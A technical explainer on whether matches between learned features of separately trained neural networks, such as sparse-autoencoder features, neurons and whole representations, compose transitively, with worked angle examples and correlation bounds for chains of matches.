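# Whether matches between learned features across neural networks compose transitively

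## What it means for features of two networks to match

Neural networks trained separately on the same data often develop similar internal features. For example, two image classifiers trained from different starting points may each contain a unit that activates on dog snouts. Researchers look for these matches by comparing networks two at a time. If a feature of network A matches a feature of B, and that feature of B matches a feature of C, do the features of A and C also match, and do they mean the same thing? Matching is transitive if the features of A and C always match in such cases. Whether it is transitive depends on what counts as a match, and researchers use the word for several procedures that behave differently.

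### Activations, neurons and features

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers called activations, and each position in the list is a neuron. In a language model, each layer computes one list per token (a word or a piece of a word). In Pythia-160m, a small language model, the list has 768 entries, so each layer represents each token as a point in a 768-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space.

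A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, though the term has no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They wrote with the third in mind, which makes recurrence across networks part of what a feature is. To match features, researchers need something they can measure, so in practice they use a neuron, or a learned direction in activation space together with its activations, to represent the feature.

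Treating features as directions relies on a hypothesis about how networks store information. Under this hypothesis, if an input contains features with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, the layer's activations are roughly x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is a fixed direction for one feature. A single neuron corresponds to a direction along one coordinate axis.

Many neurons respond to more than one property, which makes them less natural units to match across networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of one neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic and usually explain them by superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. This is possible because a space of n dimensions has only n mutually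 perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Features stored this way interfere with one another, but the interference stays low as long as few of them are present at once. In one toy model that Elhage and colleagues trained, five features share two dimensions and their directions form a pentagon. The five directions cannot all lie along the two axes, so at least one neuron responds to several features.

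A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It takes a layer's activation vector h and computes

z = σ(Eh + b),  ĥ = Dz + c,

where b and c are constant offsets. The encoder E and the nonlinear function σ turn h into a longer list z of nonnegative numbers, most of them zero for any one token. The decoder D turns z back into ĥ, an approximation of h. Training reduces the squared difference between h and ĥ while keeping z sparse. Each entry of z counts as one feature. The feature has an encoder row, which sets what it responds to, an activation zₖ, and a decoder direction dₖ, which it adds to the reconstruction in proportion to zₖ. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, for instance, trained SAEs with 16,384 features on one layer of the language model GPT-2 and let 64 of them be active on each token.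 Researchers can also ablate a feature, which means subtracting its contribution zₖdₖ from the activations and running the rest of the network on what remains.

### The problem of order

Networks trained from different random seeds start from different random weights, and nothing in training ties neuron 17 of one network to neuron 17 of another. Crisostomi, Fumero and colleagues (2024), in *C²M³*, a paper on merging several networks into one, give the short algebra behind this. Let one layer compute σ(Wx), with σ acting on each neuron separately, and let the next layer multiply the result by a matrix V. Now reorder the neurons with a permutation matrix P, and reorder the columns of V to compensate:

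VPᵀσ(PWx) = VPᵀPσ(Wx) = Vσ(Wx).

Reordering the units in a layer, along with their connections, does not change a network's output. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) compared image networks with 96 units in their first layer. Those units have about 10¹⁵⁰ equivalent orderings, and which one training reaches depends on the random seed.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that the features of an SAE can likewise be shuffled, which makes the weights look quite different but leaves the features and the function the same. Where no nonlinearity singles out the coordinate axes, as in word embeddings, one can even multiply the activations by any invertible matrix and apply the inverse to the weights that follow without changing what the model computes. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying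 Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore face two problems when they compare language models, finding the order of the features and finding the rotation.

### A similarity score and a selection rule

Matching single features requires a similarity score and a selection rule. The score assigns a number to every possible pair of features, and the rule uses those numbers to choose which pairs count as matches.

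Correlation of activations is the most widely applicable score. A researcher runs the same inputs through both networks and measures whether two features rise and fall together:

r = E[(x − μₓ)(y − μᵧ)] / (σₓσᵧ),

where x and y are the two activations, μ their means and σ here their standard deviations. The scale of the activations drops out. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, computed this for every pair of neurons across five seeds of GPT-2 over 100 million tokens, and found that only 1–5% of neurons consistently activate on the same inputs as a counterpart. The networks do have to share their inputs in a strict sense. Lan and colleagues compare only language models that cut text into the same tokens.

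The decoder cosine is the cosine of the angle between two decoder directions. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Computing it requires no data, but it is meaningful only when both SAEs write into the same activation space, as two SAEs trained on the same layer of one network do. Two separately trained networks have unrelated coordinates, so the angle between their decoder directions is not meaningful.

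Overlap of active inputs measures how often two features are active together, regardless of how strongly. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) reports the probability that matched features activate together, for SAEs on different layers of one language model. Lan and colleagues use overlap as a filter in addition to correlation, keeping a pair only if the five tokens that most activate each feature have a keyword in common.

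These scores can disagree. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, copied an SAE, keeping every decoder direction but shuffling the encoder rows among the features. Each feature and its copy have a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but the shuffling changes which inputs activate the copy. Real pairs are rarely so extreme, but two features can add the same direction on different parts of an image, and the decoder cosine does not measure that difference.

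The rule for selecting matches matters as much as the score. Suppose network A has features a₁ and a₂, network B has features b₁ and b₂, and the scores are 0.9 for a₁ with b₁, 0.8 for a₁ with b₂, 0.85 for a₂ with b₁ and 0.2 for a₂ with b₂. Four common rules select four different sets of matches from these scores.

| Rule | What it selects | Pairs in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold (here 0.7) | every pair that scores at least the threshold | a₁–b₁, a₁–b₂, a₂–b₁ |
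| Nearest neighbour, A to B | for each feature of A, the best-scoring feature of B | a₁–b₁, a₂–b₁ |
| Mutual nearest neighbour | pairs in which each feature is the other's best | a₁–b₁ |
| One-to-one assignment | the pairing of all features with the highest total score | a₁–b₂, a₂–b₁ |

The one-to-one assignment, which researchers usually compute with the Hungarian algorithm, leaves out the best single pair because it maximises the total, and 0.8 + 0.85 is greater than 0.9 + 0.2. The nearest-neighbour rule gives different pairs when one starts from B, since the nearest neighbour of b₂ is a₁. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses the mutual version to filter out such one-sided matches.

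For most features with a close counterpart, the choice of matching rule makes little difference. When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced nearest neighbours with a one-to-one assignment, the two sets of matched features overlapped by 97.8% (their intersection divided by their union). Problems arise mainly with features that have no close counterpart. Li and colleagues give the example of one network that represents human faces with six units and another that uses five. An assignment pairs five of the six sensibly, then has to give the sixth an almost unrelated partner. Paulo and Belrose report similar forced pairs among language features. One pair, with an alignment of 0.10, matches a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases with a feature for short groups of characters inside longer words.

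Researchers therefore tend to combine an assignment with a threshold. Paulo and Belrose count a feature as shared between two SAEs only if matching by encoder rows and matching by decoder directions give it the same partner, and both cosines are at least 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses nearly the same criterion but takes the absolute value of the cosine, so two exactly opposite directions count as a perfect match. Under Paulo and Belrose's definition, two SAEs with about 32,000 features, trained on the same layer of Pythia-160m, shared 42% of them, and SAEs with 131,000 features on the larger model Llama 3 8B shared 30%. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), which compares directions across seeds, also reports a decline with size, from 91.8% of 512 features to 54.5% of 32,768. Gerasimov and colleagues, who require only a decoder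 cosine of 0.7 with some feature of the other SAE, find that a feature reappears in about 75% of other runs on average, though many features recur in nearly all of their 96 SAEs, a smaller group recurs in almost none, and few fall in between. These studies use different models, SAEs and matching rules, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

### Maps and similarity indexes

Some comparisons use a map, a function that carries all the activations of one network into the space of another, instead of pairing individual features. The map is usually a matrix. Write X and Y for the activations of two networks on the same n inputs, with one row per input and one column per neuron. Linear regression finds the matrix B that brings YB closest to X, so it approximates each neuron of the first network as a weighted sum of neurons of the second. A stricter kind of map is restricted to orthogonal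 matrices, that is, rotations and reflections. *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks* (2018) found that such maps align independently trained image networks well. A map sends a feature's direction in one space to a direction in the other, but the other network's SAE may not have learned that direction, so matching features still requires a selection rule.

A similarity index compresses the comparison into one number. The best known is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for this purpose. After centring the columns, its linear form is

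CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is useful for finding which layers correspond. Across ten image networks trained from different initialisations, it picked out the counterpart of a layer 99.3% of the time. But it is unchanged when someone permutes or rotates the neurons of either network. If Y is a rotated copy of X, CKA equals 1 even when no single neuron of one resembles any single neuron of the other. A high value thus supplies no correspondence that one could follow from A to B and on to C, and only matches and maps can form a chain.

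### Three networks and a chain

Take three networks A, B and C and a feature a of A. A direct match compares A with C and selects a partner for a. A composed match first finds a's partner b in B, then finds b's partner in C. Matching is transitive if, whenever a matches b and b matches c, a also matches c under the same score and rule. For maps, the corresponding test compares the matrix fitted from A to C with the product of the matrices fitted from A to B and from B to C. Balagansky and colleagues, whose A, B and C are layers of a single model, write the composed match as an approximation to the direct one and expect the approximation to get worse with distance.

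A closely related property, cycle consistency, holds if following the matches from A to B, B to C and C back to A returns every feature to itself. Crisostomi and colleagues note that methods that match networks pair by pair do not guarantee this, and that with some of them, even following the matches from A to B and back can lead to a different neuron.

The composed and direct matches can agree even when the matched features differ in meaning. Both may pair a with the same c although c is a poor partner, as happens when an assignment pairs off leftover features. The two matches may also disagree harmlessly. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), a study of units that recur across vision models, found several units with similar activation maps for concepts such as edges and faces, so little is lost if the two matches end on different face units. Polysemantic neurons are more worrying, since a neuron in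 the intermediate network that responds to both cities and dates could link a city neuron in A to a date neuron in C.

One reason to chain matches is that it requires fewer comparisons. Among n networks there are n(n−1)/2 pairs. Paulo and Belrose ran the Hungarian algorithm 36 times to compare nine SAEs, and the 96 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues would make 4,560 pairs. Comparing just two SAEs with 32,768 features each involves more than a billion pairwise scores. Comparing every network with one common reference takes only n−1 comparisons, and the remaining matches are inferred by composition. *Rosetta Neurons* uses an image generator as the reference. It finds the mutual nearest neighbours between each classifier and the generator, then groups units of different classifiers that match the same generator unit.

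The other reason is that people want to reuse what they have learned about one network. They name features based on the inputs that activate them and edit a network by ablating features, a practice that Li examines across SAE seeds. Lan and colleagues hope that steering vectors, directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, might transfer between language models. If someone labels a feature in model A, uses a match to carry the label to its successor B, and later does the same from B to C, they have built a chain from A to C, often without comparing A and C directly.

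## Which kinds of match are transitive

Identity between features is transitive, but resemblance often is not. If a feature of network A is identical to one in B, and that one is identical to one in C, then the features of A and C are identical too. If each feature only resembles the next, the differences can add up until the first and last have little in common. An equivalence relation must be reflexive (everything bears it to itself), symmetric (if it holds in one direction, it holds in the other) and transitive. Resemblance is usually not an equivalence relation because it is usually not transitive, and most of the rules researchers use to match features across neural networks test for resemblance.

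### Equality up to a transformation

Let X, Y and Z be the activation matrices of networks A, B and C on the same inputs. Suppose that

X = YT and Y = ZS,

where T and S are permutation matrices. This means that A has the neurons of B in a different order, and B has the neurons of C in a different order. Substituting for Y gives

X = ZST.

The product of two permutation matrices is a permutation matrix, so A also has the neurons of C in a different order. The same argument works for rotations and reflections taken together, and for invertible matrices in general, because the product of two matrices of either type is another of that type. Each matrix also has an inverse of the same type, so the relation holds in both directions. A set of transformations that one can compose and invert without leaving the set is called a group, and *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams,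 Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) uses such groups to define distances between networks.

In the exact case, the composed map ST maps C onto A exactly. It is the only map that does so if the columns of Z are linearly independent, meaning no neuron of C is a weighted sum of the others. A direct fit from C to A then gives the same matrix. Otherwise, several matrices fit equally well, and a direct fit may give one other than ST. For example, if two neurons of C have identical activations, swapping them changes the permutation but not the fit.

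Groups of neurons can match exactly too. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) represents each neuron by its list of activations over all inputs, and defines two groups as an exact match if their lists span the same subspace. The paper uses this definition because the next layer only takes weighted sums of its inputs, so it can form the same sums from either group. Exact matches between groups are transitive because they require the two subspaces to be equal.

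Separately trained networks rarely match this well, so Wang and colleagues also define an approximate match. Two groups match within a tolerance ε if each neuron's activation vector lies within ε times its own length of the subspace that the other group spans. They trained five networks of each architecture from different initialisations and looked for the largest such match between corresponding layers. In most convolutional layers of the image networks they tested, very few neurons belonged to any match, and in deep networks the share was almost zero. The share was higher near the input and, in the more accurate networks, near the output, but few of the matches there involved small groups.

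Matching within a tolerance is also not transitive. Two single-neuron groups match within ε if the sine of the angle between their activation vectors is at most ε. With ε = 0.5, vectors 30° apart match. Two such matches in a row can link vectors 60° apart, which do not match because the sine of 60° is about 0.87.

Another problem with approximate matches between groups is that they are not unique. If the match is exact and the neurons within each network are linearly independent, each neuron that belongs to a match has a single smallest match containing it. Wang and colleagues show that a neuron can have several minimal matches when matching is approximate, so a researcher following a chain has to choose between them at each step.

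### Similarity above a threshold

The same thing happens with single features. Matching by decoder cosine is transitive if the threshold is exactly 1, because matched directions are then identical, but not if the threshold is lower. At the threshold of 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose used, two directions match if they are at most about 46° apart. Directions at 0°, 40° and 80° therefore form two matches with cosines of 0.77, while the cosine between the first and last is 0.17. Raising the threshold reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because if two directions only just match, a third can always be placed equally far beyond the second. Correlation behaves the same way because it is the cosine of the angle between two centred activation vectors, which also makes it possible to calculate how far a chain of matches can drift.

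Threshold matching becomes transitive if there is a gap in the similarities, so that features form tight clusters far from one another. Suppose the threshold is 20° and any two features, from any of the networks, are either at most 20° apart or more than 40° apart. If A matches B and B matches C, then A and C are at most 40° apart. No pair is between 20° and 40° apart, so A and C must be within 20° of each other and also match. Wang and colleagues need a condition of this kind to recover unique smallest matches under a tolerance. They assume that no neuron's distance from a subspace falls just above the tolerance, and that separate groups of neurons within a network point in clearly different directions.

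One-to-one assignments compose under a similar condition. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that matching by encoder rows and matching by decoder directions eventually give the same assignment between two SAEs. The proof assumes that the features of every run converge to one common set, whose members are separated by a positive margin, so that small perturbations cannot change the best assignment. Under these assumptions assignments also compose, because each feature in each run corresponds to one member of the common set, and every assignment pairs the features that correspond to the same member.

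Whole SAEs are unlikely to meet this condition. The Pythia-160m SAEs that Paulo and Belrose compared shared fewer than half of their features, so a common set could cover only part of what each SAE learns.

A chain also has to use the same score at every link. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that decoder similarity places no constraint on activation similarity. Two features can have a decoder cosine of 1 and never be active together, or have proportional activations and perpendicular decoder directions. Suppose a feature of A has the same decoder direction as a feature of B but is never active on the same inputs, and B's feature has the same activations as a feature of C but a perpendicular decoder direction. Each link is perfect under one score, but the features of A and C score 0 under both.

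### Three features in a plane

Nearest neighbours, mutual nearest neighbours and one-to-one assignments are not transitive either, as a small example shows.

Suppose three SAEs, A, B and C, are trained from different seeds on the same layer, and each has three features whose decoder directions lie in the same plane. A's features point at 0°, 120° and 240°. B's are rotated by 40°, to 40°, 160° and 280°, and C's by 80°, to 80°, 200° and 320°. The decoder cosines between A and B are as follows.

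| | B1 (40°) | B2 (160°) | B3 (280°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (0°) | 0.77 | −0.94 | 0.17 |
| A2 (120°) | 0.17 | 0.77 | −0.94 |
| A3 (240°) | −0.94 | 0.17 | 0.77 |

Of the six possible one-to-one assignments, the best pairs A1–B1, A2–B2 and A3–B3, for a total of 2.30. Pairing A1–B3, A2–B1 and A3–B2 gives 0.52, pairing A1–B2, A2–B3 and A3–B1 gives −2.82, and the other three each give 0. C is turned from B by the same 40°, so the cosines between B and C are the same. The best assignment between them therefore links B1 to C1, and the composed match of A1 is C1.

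The direct comparison between A and C gives a different answer.

| | C1 (80°) | C2 (200°) | C3 (320°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (0°) | 0.17 | −0.94 | 0.77 |
| A2 (120°) | 0.77 | 0.17 | −0.94 |
| A3 (240°) | −0.94 | 0.77 | 0.17 |

C3 points at 320°, which is 40° from A1 in the other direction. The best direct assignment links A1 to C3, A2 to C1 and A3 to C2, each with a similarity of 0.77. The composed assignment links A1 to C1, A2 to C2 and A3 to C3, each with a similarity of 0.17, so the two assignments disagree on all three features. The best matches lead from A1 to B1, then to C1, then to A2. Returning to A1 takes three trips around the loop.

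The same numbers show that the other rules are not transitive either. A1 and B1 are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are B1 and C1, but A1 and C1 are not. With a threshold of 0.7, A1 matches B1 and B1 matches C1, but A1 does not match C1. Combining an assignment with a threshold does not restore transitivity, because the matches from A1 to B1 and from B1 to C1 both pass.

Matches can fail to be transitive even when all three SAEs are equally good. Three directions spaced 120° apart can reproduce any point in the plane as a sum with nonnegative weights, using at most two of them at a time. If the activations are spread evenly around the plane, every rotation of these directions fits the data equally well, so SAEs trained from different seeds may learn different rotations. The three sets of features are equal up to a rotation, which is a transitive relation, but the matches between individual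 features are not transitive.

There is evidence that trained networks contain subspaces like this. Li and colleagues concluded that image networks share low-dimensional subspaces, but that the directions their units take within them differ from one network to another. How much this difference matters depends on the spacing of the features and the size of the turn. In the example, composed and direct assignments agree if each SAE is turned by less than 30° from the last, because the total turn then stays below 60°, half the spacing between features. The limit would be lower if the features were closer together.

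### Features that split, merge or go missing

Matches also fail to chain because networks use different numbers of units for the same property. Li and colleagues studied this in four image networks with the same architecture, trained on ImageNet from different initialisations. The four reached nearly the same accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%. The researchers compared the networks' units in several ways, gradually relaxing the requirement of one partner per unit.

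One-to-one matching left many units without a good partner. In the first convolutional layer, 17% of units in one network had no counterpart in another with a correlation above 0.5. The share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

To find one-to-many matches, they predicted each unit of one network as a weighted sum of units in another, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. Each prediction used an average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second, and was somewhat less accurate than without the penalty. In the deeper layers, even maps without the penalty predicted poorly, for reasons the researchers did not fully understand.

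These sparse maps may not stay sparse when composed. If each first-layer unit of C depends on 4.7 units of B, and each of those depends on 4.7 units of A, then each unit of C can depend on about 22 of A's 96 units. Being predictable from a few units is therefore not transitive.

Li and colleagues also grouped units from both networks by their correlations, which produced many-to-many matches, some with different numbers of units on each side. One group contained four units from one network and three from the other, all of which responded to green objects. If networks A and C each have four such units and B has three, a one-to-one assignment from A to B has to pair one of A's four with a different kind of unit. The assignment from B to C may then match that unit to one that doesn't respond to green objects, even though a direct assignment from A to C could have paired all four.

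SAE features raise the same difficulty when one SAE has a single feature where another has several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Suvorikova and colleagues analyse an idealised case in which a broad feature splits into narrow ones that divide its inputs between them and share its decoder direction. They measure activation similarity as

ρ = E[hk] / √(E[h²]E[k²]),

where h and k are the activations of the two features. Unlike correlation, this does not subtract the means. If a narrow feature accounts for a share s of the broad feature's energy, meaning its mean squared activation, then its similarity to the broad feature is √s.

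Suppose A and C each have one feature for words about mothers and another for words about fathers, while B has a single feature that covers both. If the two halves of B's feature have equal energy, each narrow feature has a similarity of √0.5, or about 0.71, to it. At a threshold of 0.7, A's mother feature matches B's feature, which matches C's father feature. But the mother and father features are never active together, so their similarity is 0. Comparing A and C directly would have paired their mother features at a similarity of 1. Decoder cosines would not reveal the error, since all of these features share one direction.

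Containment is transitive. If every input that activates a feature of A also activates a feature of B, and every input that activates that feature of B also activates a feature of C, then the feature of C covers the feature of A. Transitivity can fail when a chain of matches goes from a narrow feature to a broad one and then to a different narrow one. A symmetric score does not record which feature is broader, so it cannot be used to tell these two cases apart.

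Suvorikova and colleagues propose a measure that gives each feature a mass proportional to its energy. They then compute a transport plan, which distributes the mass of one SAE's features among the features of another and favours pairs with similar activations. In two SAEs trained on a small language model of children's stories, they found a pair of features whose top tokens both included "mom", "dad" and "my". On documents about families, 98.75% of the mass of one feature went to the other, but this made up only 54.76% of the other's mass. They caution that such fractions do not establish that two features have the same meaning.

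These fractions can be composed by multiplying them along each path and adding the products. In the mother and father example, all of the mother feature's mass goes to B's family feature, and half of that goes to each of C's two features. The composed match is ambiguous even though the direct match is not. The fractions show this ambiguity, which a rule that keeps only one partner would hide.

Another idealised case is absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs. For example, one SAE might have a feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "snake". In a second SAE, the feature for words that begin with S might not activate on "snake", because the "snake" feature also encodes the first letter. In the model of Suvorikova and colleagues, the activation similarity between the original general feature and the absorbing feature is √φ, where φ is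 the share of the general feature's energy that has been absorbed. A nearest-neighbour chain still follows the general feature if φ is small, but switches to the specific one if φ exceeds one half.

Sometimes the intermediate network B lacks a feature that A and C share. If the matching rule has a threshold, the chain stops and the researcher misses the match between A and C. This does not violate transitivity, which only concerns cases where both links exist. A nearest-neighbour rule or an assignment without a threshold has to match the feature to something in B, however poor the match, and the chain may then lead to an unrelated feature in C.

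A chain misses fewer matches when the same features tend to be absent from several networks. Gerasimov and colleagues found an average recurrence of 75%. At that rate, if absences were independent, only 56% of A's features would appear in both B and C. But most features in their SAEs recur in nearly all runs or in almost none, so a feature of A that appears in B is very likely to appear in C too, and adding an intermediate run loses fewer matches than under independence.

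### Distances between whole representations

Similarity indexes such as CKA do not pair individual features, but one can still ask whether A and C must be close if both are close to B. The relevant property is the triangle inequality,

d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C),

where d is a measure of dissimilarity. A measure is a true distance, or metric, if it satisfies this inequality, is the same in both directions, and equals zero exactly when the two representations count as equivalent.

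The triangle inequality limits how far apart A and C can be, but it does not make closeness transitive. If "close" means a distance of at most 0.2, then A and C may be up to 0.4 apart, and the ends of a five-link chain may be up to 1 apart. The inequality guarantees that the ends are as close as the links only when the distance is zero, which means equality up to a transformation.

Williams and colleagues construct true distances by searching for the transformation that best aligns two representations:

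d(A, B) = min ‖X − YQ‖,

where Q ranges over a group of permutations, rotations or other transformations that preserve lengths. Their proof of the triangle inequality uses a composed map. Let Q be the best transformation from B to A, and R the best from C to B. Then

d(A, C) ≤ ‖X − ZRQ‖ ≤ ‖X − YQ‖ + ‖YQ − ZRQ‖ = d(A, B) + d(B, C).

The composed map RQ belongs to the group, so it is a candidate for the direct map, and the best direct map is at least as good. The middle step is the triangle inequality for matrices. The last step holds because Q preserves lengths, so the distance between YQ and ZRQ equals the distance between Y and ZR.

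The proof thus bounds the error of both the composed map and the direct one, but it does not show that the two maps are the same. In the three-feature example, with decoder directions as the columns and permutations as the allowed transformations, the distance is 1.18 between A and B and between B and C. The composed assignment has an error of 2.23, within the bound of 2.37. The best direct assignment from A to C has an error of 1.18 and pairs every feature differently.

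This proof does not cover maps that stretch some directions more than others, since they can magnify an error from an earlier link. Linear regression is also asymmetric, as Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) point out in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*. Predicting A from B gives a different score from predicting B from A. Perfect prediction is transitive in one direction, so if C predicts B perfectly and B predicts A perfectly, then C predicts A perfectly. But if B predicts both A and C perfectly, A and C may not predict each other, because each may match a separate set of information in B.

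Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) treats the two networks symmetrically. It finds a weighted sum of A's neurons and a weighted sum of B's neurons that correlate as strongly as possible, then finds further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Researchers used the mean of these correlations as a similarity score, and one minus the mean as a dissimilarity. Williams and colleagues show that this dissimilarity can violate the triangle inequality, and that a small change to the formula fixes this.

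The change relies on whitening, which makes a network's activations uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. After whitening, any invertible linear map between two representations reduces to a rotation or reflection. The mean canonical correlation is the cosine of the angle that remains between the two representations after the best rotation, with each treated as one long vector. Angles satisfy the triangle inequality, but one minus the cosine does not. For example, one minus the cosine is 0.23 for each of two 40° links, or 0.47 in total, but 0.83 for the full 80°. The inverse cosine of the mean correlation gives the angle, which is a true distance.

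Williams and colleagues checked how often the older heuristic fails. They used a version that centres the activations but omits the whitening, so their counts do not describe standard CCA. They counted a pair as a violation if its direct dissimilarity exceeded the sum of the two dissimilarities through at least one third representation. They found violations in 17 of 1,128 pairs of recordings from 48 regions of the mouse brain, and in 10,128 of 100,000 randomly sampled pairs from the first layer of a collection of image networks. Each pair has many possible intermediates and counts after a single failure, so these figures are not the shares of chains that fail.

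The violations come from the scale of the heuristic. Taking the inverse cosine removes all of them without changing how pairs rank by similarity. Any threshold on the mean correlation therefore selects the same pairs as some threshold on the angle, so "close" is no more transitive after the correction than before. But the correction does give a valid limit on how far apart the ends of a chain can be. Taking the inverse cosine also turns CKA into a true distance.

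A permutation requires equal numbers of neurons, so networks of different sizes need another approach. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla, 2023) uses soft permutations, which can divide a neuron's weight among several partners. The resulting distance is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality. Harvey and colleagues give a formula for the rotation-based distance that also works for networks of unequal sizes.

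Even a true distance based on permutations is a poor guide to how well any one feature matches, because it combines the errors of all the pairs. Suppose two SAEs each have 1,000 decoder directions of unit length, and the distance between them is 1. Then 999 pairs could match perfectly while the remaining pair is 60° apart, or every pair could be about 1.8° apart.

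## How much similarity a chain of matches guarantees

The angles between features explain why matches above a threshold fail to chain, and limit how badly a chain can fail. If a feature in network A is at a small angle to a feature in B, and the feature in B is at a small angle to a feature in C, then the features in A and C cannot be far apart. This guarantee is weak at the similarities researchers usually accept as matches. Chains may still work well in practice, because the guarantee describes the worst case and real networks may be far from it.

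### The worst case

Let r_AB be the correlation between a feature of A and its match in B, and define r_BC and r_AC in the same way. Each correlation is the cosine of an angle, and Towsley, Pakianathan and Douglass (2011) proved that these angles satisfy the triangle inequality. The angle between A's feature and C's is therefore at most the sum of the two link angles, θ_AB and θ_BC. A larger angle means a smaller cosine, which gives

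r_AC ≥ cos(θ_AB + θ_BC) = r_AB·r_BC − √((1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_BC²)).

Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, derived the same inequality for cosines in general, so it also applies to decoder cosines. The two links alone cannot guarantee a higher cosine, because the three vectors may lie in one plane with B's in the middle, and then the angle between the outer two is exactly the sum of their angles to B's.

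If two links just pass the common threshold of 0.7, the guaranteed correlation between the features at the ends is only 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02, so those features may be unrelated. Two links of 0.9 guarantee a correlation of at least 0.62. For a longer chain, the guaranteed correlation is the cosine of the sum of the links' angles. Three links of 0.95 have angles of 18.2° each, or 54.6° in total, and guarantee at least 0.58.

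Safer and Watson (2008), in *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*, asked how strong the link correlations in a chain must be to guarantee a chosen correlation between its ends. If two links are equally strong, each must have a correlation of at least √((1 + g)/2) to guarantee an end-to-end correlation of g. Guaranteeing 0.7 therefore takes two links of about 0.92, or one of 0.99 and another as low as 0.79.

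For strong links, the possible loss of similarity grows with the square of the chain's length. The cosine of a small angle θ is about 1 − θ²/2, and the angles of n equal links can add up to nθ, so the chain's shortfall from 1 can be about n² times that of a single link. If each link has a similarity of 0.99, it falls short by 0.01, and a chain of three can fall short by about 0.09.

The earlier chain from a mother feature through a family feature to a father feature reaches the worst case exactly, since each link has an angle of 45° and the two ends are 90° apart. Good Morning America describes a similar case in baseball, from Langford, Schwertman and Owens (2001). Among New York Yankees players, triples correlated positively with base hits, and base hits correlated positively with home runs, but triples and home runs did not correlate positively. Triples and home runs are both kinds of base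 hit, just as mothers and fathers are both kinds of parent.

For matching criteria that ignore the sign of the similarity, the same limit applies to the absolute values, because flipping the signs of A's and C's features where needed makes both links positive. *Quasi-Triangle Inequality for Absolute Correlation Distance* (Dubrovskiy, 2022) gives the simpler rule that 1 − |r| between the end features is at most twice the sum of 1 − |r| over the two links. Two links of 0.9 thus guarantee an absolute correlation of at least 0.6, close to the exact limit of 0.62.

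The angles also limit how similar A and C can be. Schubert's aim was to speed up searches for similar items, and he used the upper limit as well,

r_AC ≤ r_AB·r_BC + √((1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_BC²)).

If a feature in network A correlates at 0.95 with a feature in B, and a candidate in C correlates with that feature of B at only 0.3, then the candidate's correlation with A's feature is at most 0.58. A researcher who requires a correlation of at least 0.7 for a match can therefore discard the candidate without comparing it with A's feature.

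A chain of close matches can still miss the best partner in C unless C's features are far enough apart. If the link angles add up to θ, the feature the chain reaches is within θ of A's feature. If every other feature of C is more than 2θ from the one reached, then all of them are more than θ from A's feature, and the chain has found the nearest neighbour. With two links of cosine 0.95, θ is 36.4°, so the other features of C must have a cosine below about 0.3 with the one reached. Many decoder directions could meet this condition, because most directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, but a feature that has split into several similar ones would not.

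### What the two links leave open

To see how likely the worst case is, one can divide each activation into a part that B's feature predicts and a part that it does not. Scale the activations a, b and c of the three features to mean 0 and variance 1. Then

a = r_AB·b + √(1 − r_AB²)·u,
c = r_BC·b + √(1 − r_BC²)·v,

where u and v are the leftovers, rescaled to variance 1. Both are uncorrelated with b, so

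r_AC = r_AB·r_BC + √((1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_BC²))·r_uv,

where r_uv is the correlation between the leftovers. *Correlation is Not (Always) Transitive* and *when is correlation transitive* both obtain the bound from this decomposition. The links determine everything in the formula except r_uv, which can be anywhere from −1 to 1. In the worst case it is −1, meaning that A and C deviate from B in exactly opposite ways.

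If A and C are related only through B, the part of A's feature that B's feature doesn't predict is uncorrelated with the part of C's feature that it doesn't predict. Then r_uv is 0, and the correlation between A and C is the product of the two links, so two links of 0.7 give 0.49. This assumption suits successive versions of one network. If developers fine-tune A into B and B into C, and each round changes the feature in a way unrelated to the round before, the correlation with A should be multiplied by the new link's correlation at each round.

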